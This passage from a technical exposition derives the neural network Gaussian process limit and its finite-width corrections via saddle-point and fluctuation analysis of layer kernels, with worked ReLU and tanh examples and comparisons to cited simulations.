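The most probable kernel, C = 1, has C̃* = 0, and the same holds beyond this example. A real C̃ multiplies the probability of each neuron's state by exp(σ_w² C̃φ²), which makes large activations more likely if C̃ is positive and less likely if it is negative. C̃* is the amount of reweighting that would make an atypical kernel typical, so it is zero for a kernel that is already typical. Helias and colleagues express this as an equation in which the derivative of the full rate function (nγ in the toy example) equals the stationary value of their conjugate variable, which absorbs the factor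 n. Both are zero at the minimum of the rate function.

### Solving for all layers at once

A deep network has a kernel and a conjugate kernel for each layer, and at the saddle point the derivatives of S with respect to all of them vanish. These equations separate into two sets, one running backwards from the output and the other forwards from the input.

Start with the derivative with respect to C_ℓ. This kernel appears twice in the action, once multiplied by −C̃_ℓ and once as the covariance of the Gaussian average in the next layer's term. Setting the derivative to zero gives

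C̃_ℓ(α,β) = ∂/∂C_ℓ(α,β) ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{γ,δ} C̃_{ℓ+1}(γ,δ) φ(h(γ)) φ(h(δ)) )⟩,

where γ and δ also label inputs. The last kernel, C_{L+1}, has no next layer, so C̃_{L+1} = 0. The normalisation argument of the previous section, which Segadlo and colleagues also cite, then applies layer by layer: the average is 1 whatever the covariance, so the derivative of its logarithm vanishes, and every conjugate kernel down to C̃_2 is zero.

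The derivative with respect to C̃_ℓ gives the other half:

C_ℓ(α,β) = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) exp(E)⟩ / ⟨exp(E)⟩,

where E stands for σ_w² Σ C̃_ℓ φφ. With C̃_ℓ = 0 both exponentials are 1, which leaves

C_{ℓ+1}(α,β) = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h(α)) φ(h(β))⟩, for ℓ = 1, …, L,

where h is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C_ℓ. The inputs fix C_1, and applying the recursion L times yields C_{L+1}. Since the backward equations leave no choice, there is only one saddle point. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) reaches the corresponding result through rate functions, proving that for fixed inputs and depth this kernel is the unique minimiser.

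The Markov chain of the previous section leads to the same recursion. With infinitely many neurons in each layer, the chain's sample average becomes an expectation by the law of large numbers, so the chain becomes deterministic.

Each entry of the new kernel needs only a two-dimensional integral, because the pair h(α), h(β) is Gaussian with a two-by-two covariance given by entries of C_ℓ. Ten images need 55 such integrals per layer, and adding an eleventh leaves those 55 results unchanged.

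### The Gaussian process limit

Putting the saddle-point kernel into the network prior removes the integral:

p(Y | X) → Π_i N(y_i; 0, C_{L+1}) as n → ∞.

The network's outputs on any fixed set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance C_{L+1}. Each entry of the kernel depends only on its own two inputs, so the distributions for different sets of inputs agree wherever the sets overlap. Together they define a Gaussian process, a random function whose covariance between x_α and x_β is C_{L+1}(α,β). This process is known as the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

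The product over i also means that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent. At finite width, two outputs of one network are uncorrelated but not independent, because they share the same random kernel. A draw of the weights that produces a large kernel makes both outputs likely to be large in magnitude. At infinite width every draw gives the same kernel, so this dependence disappears.

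Individual neurons still fluctuate at the saddle point, and only the average over the layer stops varying. Helias and Dahmen point out that physicists use the term "mean-field theory" for two approximations that differ in whether individual fluctuations survive. The older one, from the theory of magnets, takes a saddle point in a variable belonging to each atom and neglects its fluctuations. The other, from spin glasses, takes the saddle point in an auxiliary field that all the atoms share, which leaves each atom random. The network calculation is of the spin-glass type, so a pre-activation in layer ℓ still varies from neuron to neuron and from one random initialisation to another, with variance C_ℓ(α,α).

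A shorter heuristic argument gives the same kernel. Ringel and colleagues, and Helias and colleagues in an introductory passage, argue layer by layer that a pre-activation is a sum of many uncorrelated terms, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian, and then they compute its covariance. Helias and colleagues object that this argument provides no way to study finite-width corrections or the interplay between the width and the number of training examples, whereas the integral over kernels allows both.

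Segadlo and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the infinite-width limit. The number of parameters goes to infinity and does not appear in the result, so the Gaussian process is of little use for understanding how a network's abilities depend on its size. For example, C_{L+1} is the same for a network of width 1,000 as for one of width 10,000.

### The recursion for ReLU networks

For the ReLU the Gaussian average has a closed form. With one input, φ(h)² equals h² half the time and zero otherwise, so ⟨φ²⟩ = ½C_ℓ and

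C_{ℓ+1} = σ_b² + ½σ_w² C_ℓ.

Take σ_w² = 1.2 and σ_b² = 0.2. An image whose pixel values have a mean square of 1 starts at C_1 = 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, and the following kernels are 1.04, 0.824, 0.694 and 0.617. An entirely black image, with every pixel zero, starts at C_1 = 0.2 and climbs through 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435. Both sequences approach 0.5, the value that solves C = 0.2 + 0.6C, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per layer. Ten layers after the first they stand at 0.505 and 0.498, so a deep network of this kind retains almost no trace of how bright the image was. (If σ_w² is 2 or more and the biases are not zero, the kernel grows without limit instead.)

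With two inputs one also needs ⟨φ(h(α))φ(h(β))⟩. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation of the two pre-activations, and write them as projections of one two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector onto two directions an angle θ apart. Both projections are positive when the vector points into a wedge of opening π − θ, and outside the wedge the product of activations is zero. In polar coordinates the squared length averages to 2, and integrating the product of the two cosines over the wedge gives

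⟨φ(h(α))φ(h(β))⟩ = (1/2π) √(C_ℓ(α,α) C_ℓ(β,β)) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ].

This is the arc-cosine formula. At θ = 0 it reduces to ½C_ℓ, as it should.

Now let σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, and choose two perpendicular inputs of equal length. The variances stay constant from layer to layer, since ½σ_w² = 1, and the correlation ρ changes according to

ρ_{ℓ+1} = (1/π) [ √(1 − ρ_ℓ²) + (π − arccos ρ_ℓ) ρ_ℓ ].

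Starting from ρ_1 = 0, the next three values are 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605, so two images that begin at 90° are at 71°, 60° and 53° in the layers that follow. The first increase occurs because a ReLU never gives a negative output. A neuron's pre-activations for the two images are independent, but its activations have the same positive mean, which makes the pre-activations in the next layer positively correlated.

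An odd activation function has no such common part. Segadlo and colleagues also use φ(h) = erf(√π h/2), an S-shaped function much like the hyperbolic tangent. The average again has a closed form, an arcsine, which is zero when the two pre-activations are uncorrelated. Without biases, two perpendicular inputs therefore remain uncorrelated in every layer.

### A simulation of the mean kernel

Segadlo and colleagues compared the recursion with simulated ReLU networks of width 2,000 with 30 hidden layers, using σ_w² = 1.6 and σ_b² = 0.2. They fed in one random input of 100,000 numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and averaged the mean square of the pre-activations in each layer over 100 networks. The predicted mean square starts near 3.4 and falls to within half a percent of its limit, 1.0, by the thirtieth layer, and the simulated averages lie on this curve.

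For feedforward ReLU networks, though, this agreement confirms the algebra and the code but can't reveal an error in the large-width approximation. With one input, the expected value of the next kernel is σ_b² + ½σ_w² C_ℓ. Because this is linear in C_ℓ, averaging both sides over all draws of the weights shows that the mean kernel obeys the recursion exactly at every width. Averaging over enough networks of width 10 would give the same curve.

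Segadlo and colleagues repeated the simulation with the error function, for which the recursion is nonlinear and the mean kernel of a finite network need not follow it. The agreement was again good, and this time it supports the approximation at width 2,000. They also tested directly whether the outputs were Gaussian. For networks with 15 hidden layers and sets of ten random inputs, they drew the weights 2,000 times and measured a statistical distance between the joint distribution of the ten outputs and the predicted Gaussian. The distance fell quickly as the layers widened.

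### When the approximation holds

The argument holds only if n is large compared with everything else in the exponent. Helias and colleagues compare n with the number of inputs, m. The logarithm of the output density N(y; 0, C) contains −½yᵀC⁻¹y and −½ ln det C, which both grow in proportion to m. The rate function of the kernel grows in proportion to n. If m is fixed, the output terms are negligible when locating the saddle point. If m grows along with n, these terms shift the saddle point, and C̃ is no longer zero once training data fix the outputs.

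The same limitation appears in the kernel itself for a linear network with φ(h) = h, σ_w = 1 and no biases. Suppose the m inputs are perpendicular and scaled so that the infinite-width kernel is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. At width 1,000 with ten inputs, the eigenvalues of the actual kernel C_2 lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.2. With 1,000 inputs, a typical entry of the matrix is still within 0.05 of its limit, but the small errors in a million entries add up and the eigenvalues spread from 0 to about 4.

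The previous section assumed a fixed number of outputs. This matters because enough outputs can reveal that the kernel isn't exactly 1. In the toy network, the kernel of a particular draw typically differs from 1 by about √(2/n). The mean square of k outputs for the same input estimates that kernel with a relative error of about √(2/k). When k is comparable to n, this error is small enough to detect the difference, so the outputs can't be treated as independent Gaussians of variance 1.

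Depth must stay fixed too, because each layer adds its own sampling error. In a linear network with L hidden layers, σ_w = 1 and no biases, an input with C_1 = 1 has a final kernel whose mean is 1 and whose mean square is (1 + 2/n)^L. For fixed L, the mean square tends to 1 as n grows, so the kernel stops fluctuating. If L = n, it tends to e² ≈ 7.4, so the kernel still fluctuates at infinite width. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, stresses that the limits of large width and large depth do not commute, and uses L/n as a measure of effective depth. The restriction is milder if disturbances of the kernel die out exponentially with depth, as they do for a ReLU with σ_w² < 2. Segadlo and colleagues note that extra layers then stop mattering once the statistics have become stationary.

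Every hidden layer has to be wide. If one layer had only ten neurons, the next kernel would have the sampling error of a ten-neuron average, however wide the other layers were, and later layers would pass that error on.

Non-Gaussian weights give the same limit, as the previous section explained, but only if their tails are light enough. Hanin's version of the theorem assumes centred, independent weights with light tails, and Ringel and colleagues assume tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Finite variance is the essential requirement. If the weights have infinite variance, as with a Cauchy distribution, a few exceptionally large weights dominate each sum no matter how many neurons contribute, and the limit is not Gaussian.

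Whether the average of exp(σ_w² C̃φ²) is finite depends on the activation function φ and the path of integration over C̃. On the imaginary axis, the exponential has absolute value one, so its average is finite for any φ, but on the real axis the average may be infinite. The single-input ReLU average from the previous section, ½ + ½(1 − 2σ_w² C̃ C_{ℓ−1})^{−1/2}, becomes infinite at C̃ = 1/(2σ_w² C_{ℓ−1}), and for larger real C̃ the integral diverges. Vogel (2024), in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation*, shows that the average is finite for all real arguments only if φ grows more slowly than linearly. This does not affect the typical kernel, because its saddle point, C̃ = 0, lies on the imaginary axis. For an unusually large kernel, one has to shift the path to the right without reaching the singularity.

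The saddle-point equation sometimes has no solution, though this does not happen for any of the common activation functions. Vogel's example is an activation function φ(h) equal to h − 1 for positive h and zero otherwise. If the pre-activations have variance 1, the layer average of φ² is typically about 0.20, and the equation has no solution when that average exceeds about 0.57. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which is usually used to get the rate function from the generating function, can fail in such a case, so Vogel proves the result for ReLU-like functions by another route.

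For φ(h) = h² the average diverges at every positive C̃. Hanin's theorem still covers this function, because it requires only that φ grow no faster than some power of h. The Gaussian limit depends on the kernel's typical value, and for that a finite ⟨φ²⟩ in each layer is enough. The divergence changes the probability of very large kernels.

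## Fluctuations around the saddle point: corrections at finite width

At finite width n, the kernel differs from its saddle-point value in two ways. It varies between random draws of the weights, with a variance proportional to 1/n, and its mean over many draws shifts from the saddle-point value by an amount also proportional to 1/n. Kawase and Ota (2026), in *Collective Kernel EFT for Pre-activation ResNets*, point out that an ensemble of networks can have an accurate mean kernel and still vary noticeably from run to run, or vary little around a shifted mean. Expanding the action S to second order around the saddle point gives the variance, and calculating the shift of the mean also requires one third-order term.

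Most of what follows concerns a single input, so each kernel C_ℓ is one number.

### The Hessian and its inverse

A Gaussian with action −½zᵀK⁻¹z has Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) −K⁻¹, so its covariance K is minus the inverse of the Hessian. Near a saddle point, the same rule gives the covariances of C and C̃ to leading order in 1/n.

The toy network with one hidden layer, φ(h) = h and σ_w = 1 shows the pattern in a two-by-two matrix. Its action is n{−C̃C − ½ ln(1 − 2C̃)}, and the saddle point is C = 1, C̃ = 0. Differentiating twice with respect to C gives 0, once with respect to each variable gives −n, and twice with respect to C̃ gives 2n. In the order (C, C̃), the Hessian and minus its inverse are

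( 0, −n ; −n, 2n ) and ( 2/n, 1/n ; 1/n, 0 ).

The first entry of the second matrix is the variance of the kernel. It equals 2/n, exactly the variance of the chi-squared distribution found earlier for this network.

A deep network has the same four blocks, each with one row and column per layer. The C–C block is zero because S vanishes at C̃ = 0 for any kernels, by the earlier normalisation argument. The integral still confines the kernels through their coupling to C̃.

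The mixed block contains that coupling. The kernel C_ℓ appears in the action multiplied by −nC̃_ℓ, which contributes −n. It also sets the spread of the pre-activations whose average produces C_{ℓ+1}, which contributes nF_ℓ, where

F_ℓ = σ_w² ∂⟨φ²⟩/∂C_ℓ.

F_ℓ is the slope of the kernel recursion. If C_ℓ is slightly too large, C_{ℓ+1} is too large by F_ℓ times as much.

The C̃–C̃ block contains the second derivative of a cumulant generating function, which is a variance. The entry for C̃_{ℓ+1} is nG_ℓ, where

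G_ℓ = σ_w⁴ Var φ² = σ_w⁴ (⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²),

and the averages are over a Gaussian pre-activation of variance C_ℓ. With δC_ℓ for the distance of the kernel from its saddle-point value, and δC_1 = 0 because the input fixes the first kernel, the action to second order is

S ≈ n Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} { −C̃_{ℓ+1} (δC_{ℓ+1} − F_ℓ δC_ℓ) + ½ G_ℓ C̃_{ℓ+1}² }.

Segadlo and colleagues invert this Hessian for all layers at once. The mixed block of the inverse is a response function. To see why, add a small number ε to the kernel C_ℓ by hand. This adds nεC̃_ℓ to the exponent, so the average of a later kernel C_m changes by nε⟨δC_m C̃_ℓ⟩, and the inversion gives

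n⟨δC_m C̃_ℓ⟩ = F_ℓ F_{ℓ+1} ⋯ F_{m−1} for m > ℓ.

The result is 1 for m = ℓ and 0 for m < ℓ, so a disturbance travels only towards the output. (The linear-response formula in the original paper omits the factor n on the left.) The C̃–C̃ block of the inverse is zero, as in the toy network. The remaining block is the covariance of the kernels across random draws of the weights.

### Noise made in each layer and passed on

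The covariance is easiest to read after integrating the quadratic action over C̃. The integral over each C̃_{ℓ+1} is Gaussian and leaves a Gaussian density for the combination δC_{ℓ+1} − F_ℓ δC_ℓ, with variance G_ℓ/n. In other words,

δC_{ℓ+1} = F_ℓ δC_ℓ + ξ_ℓ,

where the ξ_ℓ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance G_ℓ/n. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by F_ℓ and adds a fresh one, which is the sampling error from estimating the average of σ_w²φ² with n neurons. It is the Markov chain of kernels from the derivation of the action, linearised around its infinite-width path.

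Squaring and averaging gives Var C_{ℓ+1} = F_ℓ² Var C_ℓ + G_ℓ/n, and unrolling this from the first layer to the output gives

Var C_{L+1} = (1/n) Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} ( Π_{k=ℓ+1}^{L} F_k² ) G_ℓ.

Each term is the noise from one layer multiplied by the factor by which the remaining layers amplify or damp it. If the layers have different widths, G_ℓ is divided by the width of layer ℓ. By the same rule, the covariance of C_ℓ and C_m for m > ℓ is F_ℓ ⋯ F_{m−1} times the variance of C_ℓ.

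Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023) derive the same recursion in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, one layer at a time, using Feynman diagrams to count pairs of neurons. The variance of an average over n neurons is a double sum over pairs, divided by n². The n pairs of a neuron with itself contribute G_ℓ/n. The n(n − 1) pairs of different neurons contribute only because the neurons are not independent. They all share the random kernel C_ℓ, so a draw with a large C_ℓ makes all their activations large together, which adds F_ℓ² Var C_ℓ to the variance.

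The formula can be checked at any depth against the deep linear network of the previous section, with σ_w = 1, no biases and C_1 = 1. Every layer has F_ℓ = 1 and G_ℓ = 2, so the formula gives a variance of 2L/n. This agrees with the exact variance, (1 + 2/n)^L − 1, as long as L is much smaller than n. At width 100, the formula gives 0.20 for ten layers and 2 for a hundred, while the exact values are 0.219 and 6.24.

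To second order in the expansion of the action, the kernel fluctuations are Gaussian. The exact distribution in the toy network is skewed towards large kernels, with a skewness of √(8/n), or 0.28 at width 100. This skewness comes from the cubic terms of the action, which the second-order expansion omits.

### A ReLU network in numbers

For the ReLU, ⟨φ²⟩ = ½C and ⟨φ⁴⟩ = (3/2)C², half of the corresponding Gaussian moments. Therefore

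F = ½σ_w² and G = (5/4) σ_w⁴ C².

Take σ_w² = 1.2 and σ_b² = 0.2 again, so that the kernel settles at 0.5. Then F = 0.6, and a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in −1/ln 0.6 ≈ 1.96 layers. The network's memory of a disturbance is about two layers long. Deep in the network G is 0.45, and the variance levels off where the damping of old noise balances the production of new noise:

Var C → 0.45/[(1 − 0.36) n] ≈ 0.70/n.

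The last hidden layer produces 64% of this variance, the layer before it 23%, and all earlier layers together 13%. The standard deviation is 17% of the kernel at width 100 and just under 4% at width 2,000.

The approach to this plateau depends on the input. The table shows this for the two images used earlier for the kernel recursion, one whose pixel values have a mean square of 1 (C_1 = 1.4) and one that is entirely black (C_1 = 0.2).

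| Kernel | Bright image: mean | Bright image: n × variance | Black image: mean | Black image: n × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_2 | 1.040 | 3.53 | 0.320 | 0.07 |
| C_3 | 0.824 | 3.22 | 0.392 | 0.21 |
| C_4 | 0.694 | 2.38 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| C_6 | 0.570 | 1.31 | 0.477 | 0.55 |
| C_11 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 0.498 | 0.69 |
| Deep limit | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.70 |

The noise G grows with the square of the kernel, so the variance starts at five times the plateau value for a bright image and at one tenth of the plateau value for a black image.

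The damping also means that a narrow layer affects the final kernel less the further it is from the output. Suppose that every layer has 2,000 neurons except one, which has ten. If the narrow layer is the last, it alone gives the final kernel a standard deviation of 42%. If it is five layers earlier, the later layers reduce its contribution to about 3%, which is less than the combined contribution of the wide layers.

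For a single input, the ReLU also allows a test of the expansion itself. Given C_ℓ, the mean of C_{ℓ+1} is linear in C_ℓ and its variance is (5/4)σ_w⁴C_ℓ²/n, at any width. Averaging over C_ℓ gives an exact recursion, in which the mean of C_ℓ² replaces the square of the mean:

Var C_{ℓ+1} = F² Var C_ℓ + (5σ_w⁴/4n) [ (mean of C_ℓ)² + Var C_ℓ ].

With the same parameters, the exact plateau of the variance at width n is 0.45/(0.64n − 1.8). The leading-order value of 0.70/n is 3% too low at width 100 and 28% too low at width 10. At width 2 the variance has no plateau and eventually grows by 26% per layer, although the mean kernel still settles at 0.5.

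### Measurements

Segadlo and colleagues measured the variance of the final kernel in feedforward ReLU networks with these values of σ_w² and σ_b². They fixed one input of four random numbers, used 16 hidden layers, and drew the weights and biases 100 times at each of several widths. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the width, as the formula predicts. The feedforward networks followed the prediction more closely than the recurrent networks in the same experiment. At a fixed width of 2,000, the variance first rose with depth and then levelled off. The table shows that this rise depends on the input, and that a bright enough image would have given a curve that falls towards the same plateau.

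A variance estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of about 14%. The experiment therefore supports the 1/n law and the approximate size of its coefficient. The next correction for this network is about 3% at width 100 and smaller in wider networks, so the experiment can't resolve it, but the exact recursion gives it.

A second experiment tested the response function by varying the input. For each input, Segadlo and colleagues averaged the kernel over 100 networks of width 500. The spread of the averaged kernels across inputs decayed exponentially with depth, in good agreement with the product of the F's. This is a weak test for a ReLU, because the mean kernel follows the infinite-width recursion exactly, so the factor of 0.6 per layer would have been the same at width 5.

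The measured variance depends on which kernel a simulation records. The mean square of the n pre-activations in layer ℓ is as easy to record as C_ℓ, but it scatters around C_ℓ because it is an average over finitely many draws. This scatter adds 2C_ℓ²/n to the variance, which would raise the plateau in the example above from 0.70/n to 1.20/n. Kawase and Ota attribute a difference between their covariance and that of Banta and colleagues to this extra term.

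### Several inputs

With m inputs, C_ℓ is a matrix, and F_ℓ becomes the array of derivatives of each entry of the next kernel with respect to each entry of C_ℓ. Banta and colleagues call this array a susceptibility. G_ℓ becomes the covariance of the products σ_w²φ(h(α))φ(h(β)). The variance formula otherwise keeps its form.

Inputs share the same weights, so their kernel errors are correlated. The noise that one layer adds to C(α,α) and C(β,β) has the covariance

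(σ_w⁴/n) [ ⟨φ(h(α))² φ(h(β))²⟩ − ⟨φ(h(α))²⟩⟨φ(h(β))²⟩ ].

For the ReLU there is a closed form, which Segadlo and colleagues use for two time steps of a recurrent network. With θ for the angle whose cosine is the correlation of the two pre-activations,

⟨φ(h(α))² φ(h(β))²⟩ = (1/2π) C(α,α) C(β,β) [ 3 sin θ cos θ + (π − θ)(1 + 2cos²θ) ].

The two errors are uncorrelated at θ = 90°, have a correlation of 0.37 at 60°, and coincide at 0°. A draw of the weights that gives an unusually large kernel for one photograph therefore tends to do the same for similar photographs.

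### The shift of the mean kernel

The quadratic action is symmetric under changing the signs of all the δC and C̃, so it leaves the mean kernel at the saddle point. To find the shift, start from a statement that holds at any width:

mean of C_{ℓ+1} = σ_b² + σ_w² × (mean of M(C_ℓ)), where M(C) = ⟨φ²⟩ for a pre-activation of variance C.

If M is a straight line, the mean of M(C_ℓ) is M at the mean of C_ℓ, and the mean kernel follows the infinite-width recursion exactly. If M is curved, fluctuations in C_ℓ change its average. Write the mean of C_ℓ as its saddle-point value plus D_ℓ/n, and write V_ℓ for n Var C_ℓ. Expanding M to second order gives

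D_{ℓ+1} = F_ℓ D_ℓ + ½σ_w² M″(C_ℓ) V_ℓ.

The shift in the mean kernel at each layer combines the shift propagated from the previous layer with a new term, the product of the curvature and the variance. C_1 doesn't fluctuate, so C_2 has no shift and the first shift appears in C_3. The mean kernel of a network with a single hidden layer therefore equals the infinite-width kernel exactly.

The shift comes from the cubic term ½nσ_w² M″ C̃_{ℓ+1} δC_ℓ² in the action. The other cubic terms, which contain C̃² or C̃³, do not shift the mean at this order because their contributions would require either a correlation between two conjugate kernels or a response that runs from a later layer to an earlier one, and both are zero. The recursion of Banta and colleagues has ⅛σ_w² times the average fourth derivative of φ² in place of ½σ_w²M″. The two agree because differentiating a Gaussian average with respect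 to its variance gives half the average second derivative, so M″ is a quarter of the average fourth derivative.

For a ReLU and one input, M(C) = ½C is a straight line and the shift is zero in every layer. For the hyperbolic tangent, M is curved. The function saturates at ±1, so ⟨tanh²⟩ rises more and more slowly as C grows, and a kernel that is sometimes too large and sometimes too small produces less activity on average than one that is always right. Take σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² ≈ 0.21, for which the infinite-width kernel settles at 1. Numerical integration gives M″ ≈ −0.171, F ≈ 0.36 and G ≈ 0.39. The variance then levels off at 0.45/n and the shift at

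D/n = ½σ_w² M″V/[(1 − F) n] ≈ −0.12/n.

At width 100 the mean kernel is 0.0012 below its infinite-width value, while the kernel of a single network has a standard deviation of 0.067. Reducing the standard error of the mean to the size of this shift therefore requires averaging over about 3,000 networks, and this number grows in proportion to the width. The earlier test with the error function averaged over only 100 networks of width 2,000, so its agreement with the infinite-width recursion does not show whether a shift of this size exists.

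Even so, a calculation to order 1/n has to include the shift, because a kernel variance of order 1/n changes averages by the same order. Segadlo and colleagues insert Gaussian kernel fluctuations into the network prior to obtain its non-Gaussian part, but centre them on the saddle point. This calculation is complete to order 1/n for their ReLU example with one input, but for a hyperbolic tangent with two or more hidden layers, the output variance also needs the correction D/n.

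The mean also shifts in a ReLU network with two inputs, because the arc-cosine formula for the off-diagonal entries is nonlinear. With σ_w² = 2, no biases and two perpendicular inputs for which C_1(α,α) = 1, the infinite-width value of C_3(α,β) is 0.494. Expanding the formula to second order, with the covariances of all three entries of C_2, gives a mean of 0.494 − 0.29/n, so finite width makes the two inputs look slightly less alike on average.

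### An earlier theory for slow variation over depth

Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein (2017), in *A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory*, had already described how these fluctuations vary from layer to layer. Like this calculation, theirs starts with delta functions and an average over Gaussian weights, but they then integrate over the auxiliary variables and introduce no collective ones. The result is a joint distribution of all the pre-activations in which each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Physicists call this a lattice model, and here the lattice is a chain of layers. The paper writes the distribution as exp(−U), so U is minus the action.

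To avoid dealing with the two ends of the chain, Schoenholz and colleagues join the last layer to the first and study the resulting ring. Nobody uses such a network, but far from the input an ordinary deep network should behave in the same way. Their first case is a linear network with σ_w² < 1, where only the length r_ℓ of the list of pre-activations in layer ℓ matters. The most probable length is

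r* = √( nσ_b²/(1 − σ_w²) ),

and for small deviations ε_ℓ = r_ℓ − r* the energy is

U = ((1 − σ_w²)/σ_b²) Σ_ℓ [ (1 + σ_w⁴) ε_ℓ² − 2σ_w² ε_ℓ ε_{ℓ−1} ].

On a ring, the sum equals Σ_ℓ (ε_ℓ − σ_w² ε_{ℓ−1})². This is the autoregressive process again, since a linear network has F = σ_w². The sum's coefficient also agrees with the noise variance 2C²/n that the kernel calculation gives for the mean square r_ℓ²/n. The two methods therefore give the same theory of small fluctuations.

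A Fourier transform along the depth of the network separates the fluctuations into independent waves. A wave that advances by an angle q per layer has a variance proportional to

1/(1 + σ_w⁴ − 2σ_w² cos q).

Fluctuations that vary slowly with depth dominate. At σ_w² = 0.9, a fluctuation that is uniform over depth has 361 times the variance of one that alternates in sign from layer to layer.

For slow waves the difference between neighbouring layers is nearly a derivative, and the sum over layers is nearly an integral. With a continuous depth coordinate x, the energy becomes

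U[ε] = ((1 − σ_w²)/σ_b²) ∫ dx [ (1 − σ_w²)² ε(x)² + σ_w² (dε/dx)² ].

This is an effective field theory in the usual physics sense, a simplified theory for variation over distances much longer than the lattice spacing. Its field ε(x) is a function of depth, whereas the kernel theory has one variable per layer. The correlation length is σ_w/(1 − σ_w²) layers. The exact length for the discrete process is −1/ln σ_w², so one can check the error from treating depth as continuous. Both lengths are 9.49 layers at σ_w² = 0.9, and they are 1.94 and 1.96 at 0.6. They differ clearly only when the correlation length is less than one layer, as at σ_w² = 0.02, where they are 0.14 and 0.26. Both diverge as σ_w² approaches 1, the critical value for a linear network.

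Schoenholz and colleagues tested the layer-by-layer theory on ordinary networks with 1,024 layers of width 200 and σ_b² = 0.01. They drew 200 networks for each setting, discarded the first 512 layers to let the effect of the input die away, and computed the variance of each Fourier wave. They report strong agreement with the prediction for seven values of σ_w² between 0.02 and 0.98. These measurements favour the coupled theory over an earlier mean-field theory by Poole and colleagues, which treats the layers as independent and predicts no correlation between them.

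The assumption of small fluctuations is questionable at the top of the σ_w² range. At σ_w² = 0.98 and width 200, the predicted standard deviation of r_ℓ²/n is half its mean. The exact variance, which is known for a linear network, is 32% larger than the leading-order value.

For ReLU networks, the theory needs three variables per layer, which are the lengths of the positive and negative parts of the pre-activations and the number k of positive pre-activations. Only the positive part influences the next layer, so the kernel theory does not need the other two variables. The paper reports that the same kind of simulation, with σ_w² between 0.02 and 1.94, again agreed with the predictions. But the printed formula seems to be missing a factor of two in the terms that contain k. Each pre-activation is positive with probability ½, so k has variance n/4 for any σ_w, while the printed formula gives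 0.4n when σ_w is close to zero.

The linear theory looks the same if the order of the layers is reversed, and Schoenholz and colleagues conclude that information can travel equally well forwards and backwards through the network. This symmetry concerns only correlations. Knowing that layer 10 has an unusually large kernel is as informative about layer 9 as about layer 11, but changing the weights that feed layer 10 alters only layer 11. An energy for the pre-activations alone does not show this difference directly, but the response function does, because it is zero for every earlier layer.

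## The distribution of the outputs: interactions, tails and rare events

Given the last kernel, C_{L+1}, the outputs are exactly Gaussian. Every departure from a Gaussian therefore comes from the variation of C_{L+1} across draws of the weights. For a single input, this kernel is a scalar C with mean C̄ and variance Var C, which is of order 1/n.

### A mixture of Gaussians

Integrating the network prior over every variable except the last kernel leaves

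p(Y | X) = ∫ dC P(C) Π_i N(y_i; 0, C),

where P(C) is the probability density of the last kernel. This is a mixture of Gaussians that all have mean zero and differ only in their covariance. It holds at any width and for any activation function, provided that the weights and biases of the output layer are Gaussian.

For one input and one output, the moment generating function is ⟨exp(jy)⟩ = ⟨exp(½Cj²)⟩, which is the generating function of the kernel evaluated at ½j². Its logarithm is

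W(j) = ½ C̄ j² + ⅛ Var C j⁴ + (1/48) κ₃(C) j⁶ + …,

where κ₃(C) is the third cumulant of the kernel. So each cumulant of the kernel fixes one cumulant of the output. The variance of the output is C̄, its fourth cumulant is 3 Var C, and its sixth is 15κ₃(C). Since a variance can't be negative, the fourth cumulant is positive for every finite network whose kernel fluctuates. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has more probability near zero and far from it than a single Gaussian of the same variance, and less in between.

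The excess kurtosis, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, measures the size of the effect. For the ReLU network with σ_w² = 1.2 and σ_b² = 0.2, it settles at about 8.4/n in deep layers, or 0.08 at width 100. The standard error of an excess kurtosis estimated from N draws is about √(24/N), so an experiment needs about 14,000 networks for this value to be two standard errors above zero.

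Two outputs y_1 and y_2 of the same network have the generating function

W(j_1, j_2) = ½ C̄ (j_1² + j_2²) + ⅛ Var C (j_1² + j_2²)² + …

There is no term in j_1 j_2, so the outputs are uncorrelated. But the last term contains ¼ Var C j_1² j_2², so their squares have covariance Var C. In the ReLU example at width 100, the correlation between the squares is about 1.4%. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, point to this dependence between outputs as the main reason finite networks are harder to analyse than infinite ones.

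Rotating the axes doesn't make the two outputs independent. Their joint density depends only on y_1² + y_2², so rotation leaves it unchanged, and the only rotationally symmetric distribution with independent components is the Gaussian. The outputs therefore interact in the sense of the first section.

### The effective action for the outputs

To get an action, go back to the stage of the derivation where each output still has its response field ỹ_i. The exponent there is Σ_i ỹ_i y_i + ½C Σ_i ỹ_i². Averaging over the kernel, as Segadlo and colleagues do to first order in its fluctuations, gives

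S(y, ỹ) = Σ_i ỹ_i y_i + ½ C̄ Σ_i ỹ_i² + ⅛ Var C (Σ_i ỹ_i²)² + …,

where the omitted terms are of order 1/n² or smaller. The quartic term contains products ỹ_i² ỹ_j² and so couples every output to every other with the same strength.

With several inputs, the coefficient becomes ⅛ Cov(C(α,β), C(γ,δ)), and the term contains two response fields of one output, on inputs α and β, and two of another output (or the same one), on inputs γ and δ. Ten inputs give 1,540 separate coefficients. The network's parameters determine all of them, whereas some other field theories fit their quartic couplings to simulated outputs. In most physical theories, fields interact only at the same point, but here the interaction is non-local and can couple fields on four very different inputs. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) starts from a non-local quartic interaction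 of this type in its theory of trained networks.

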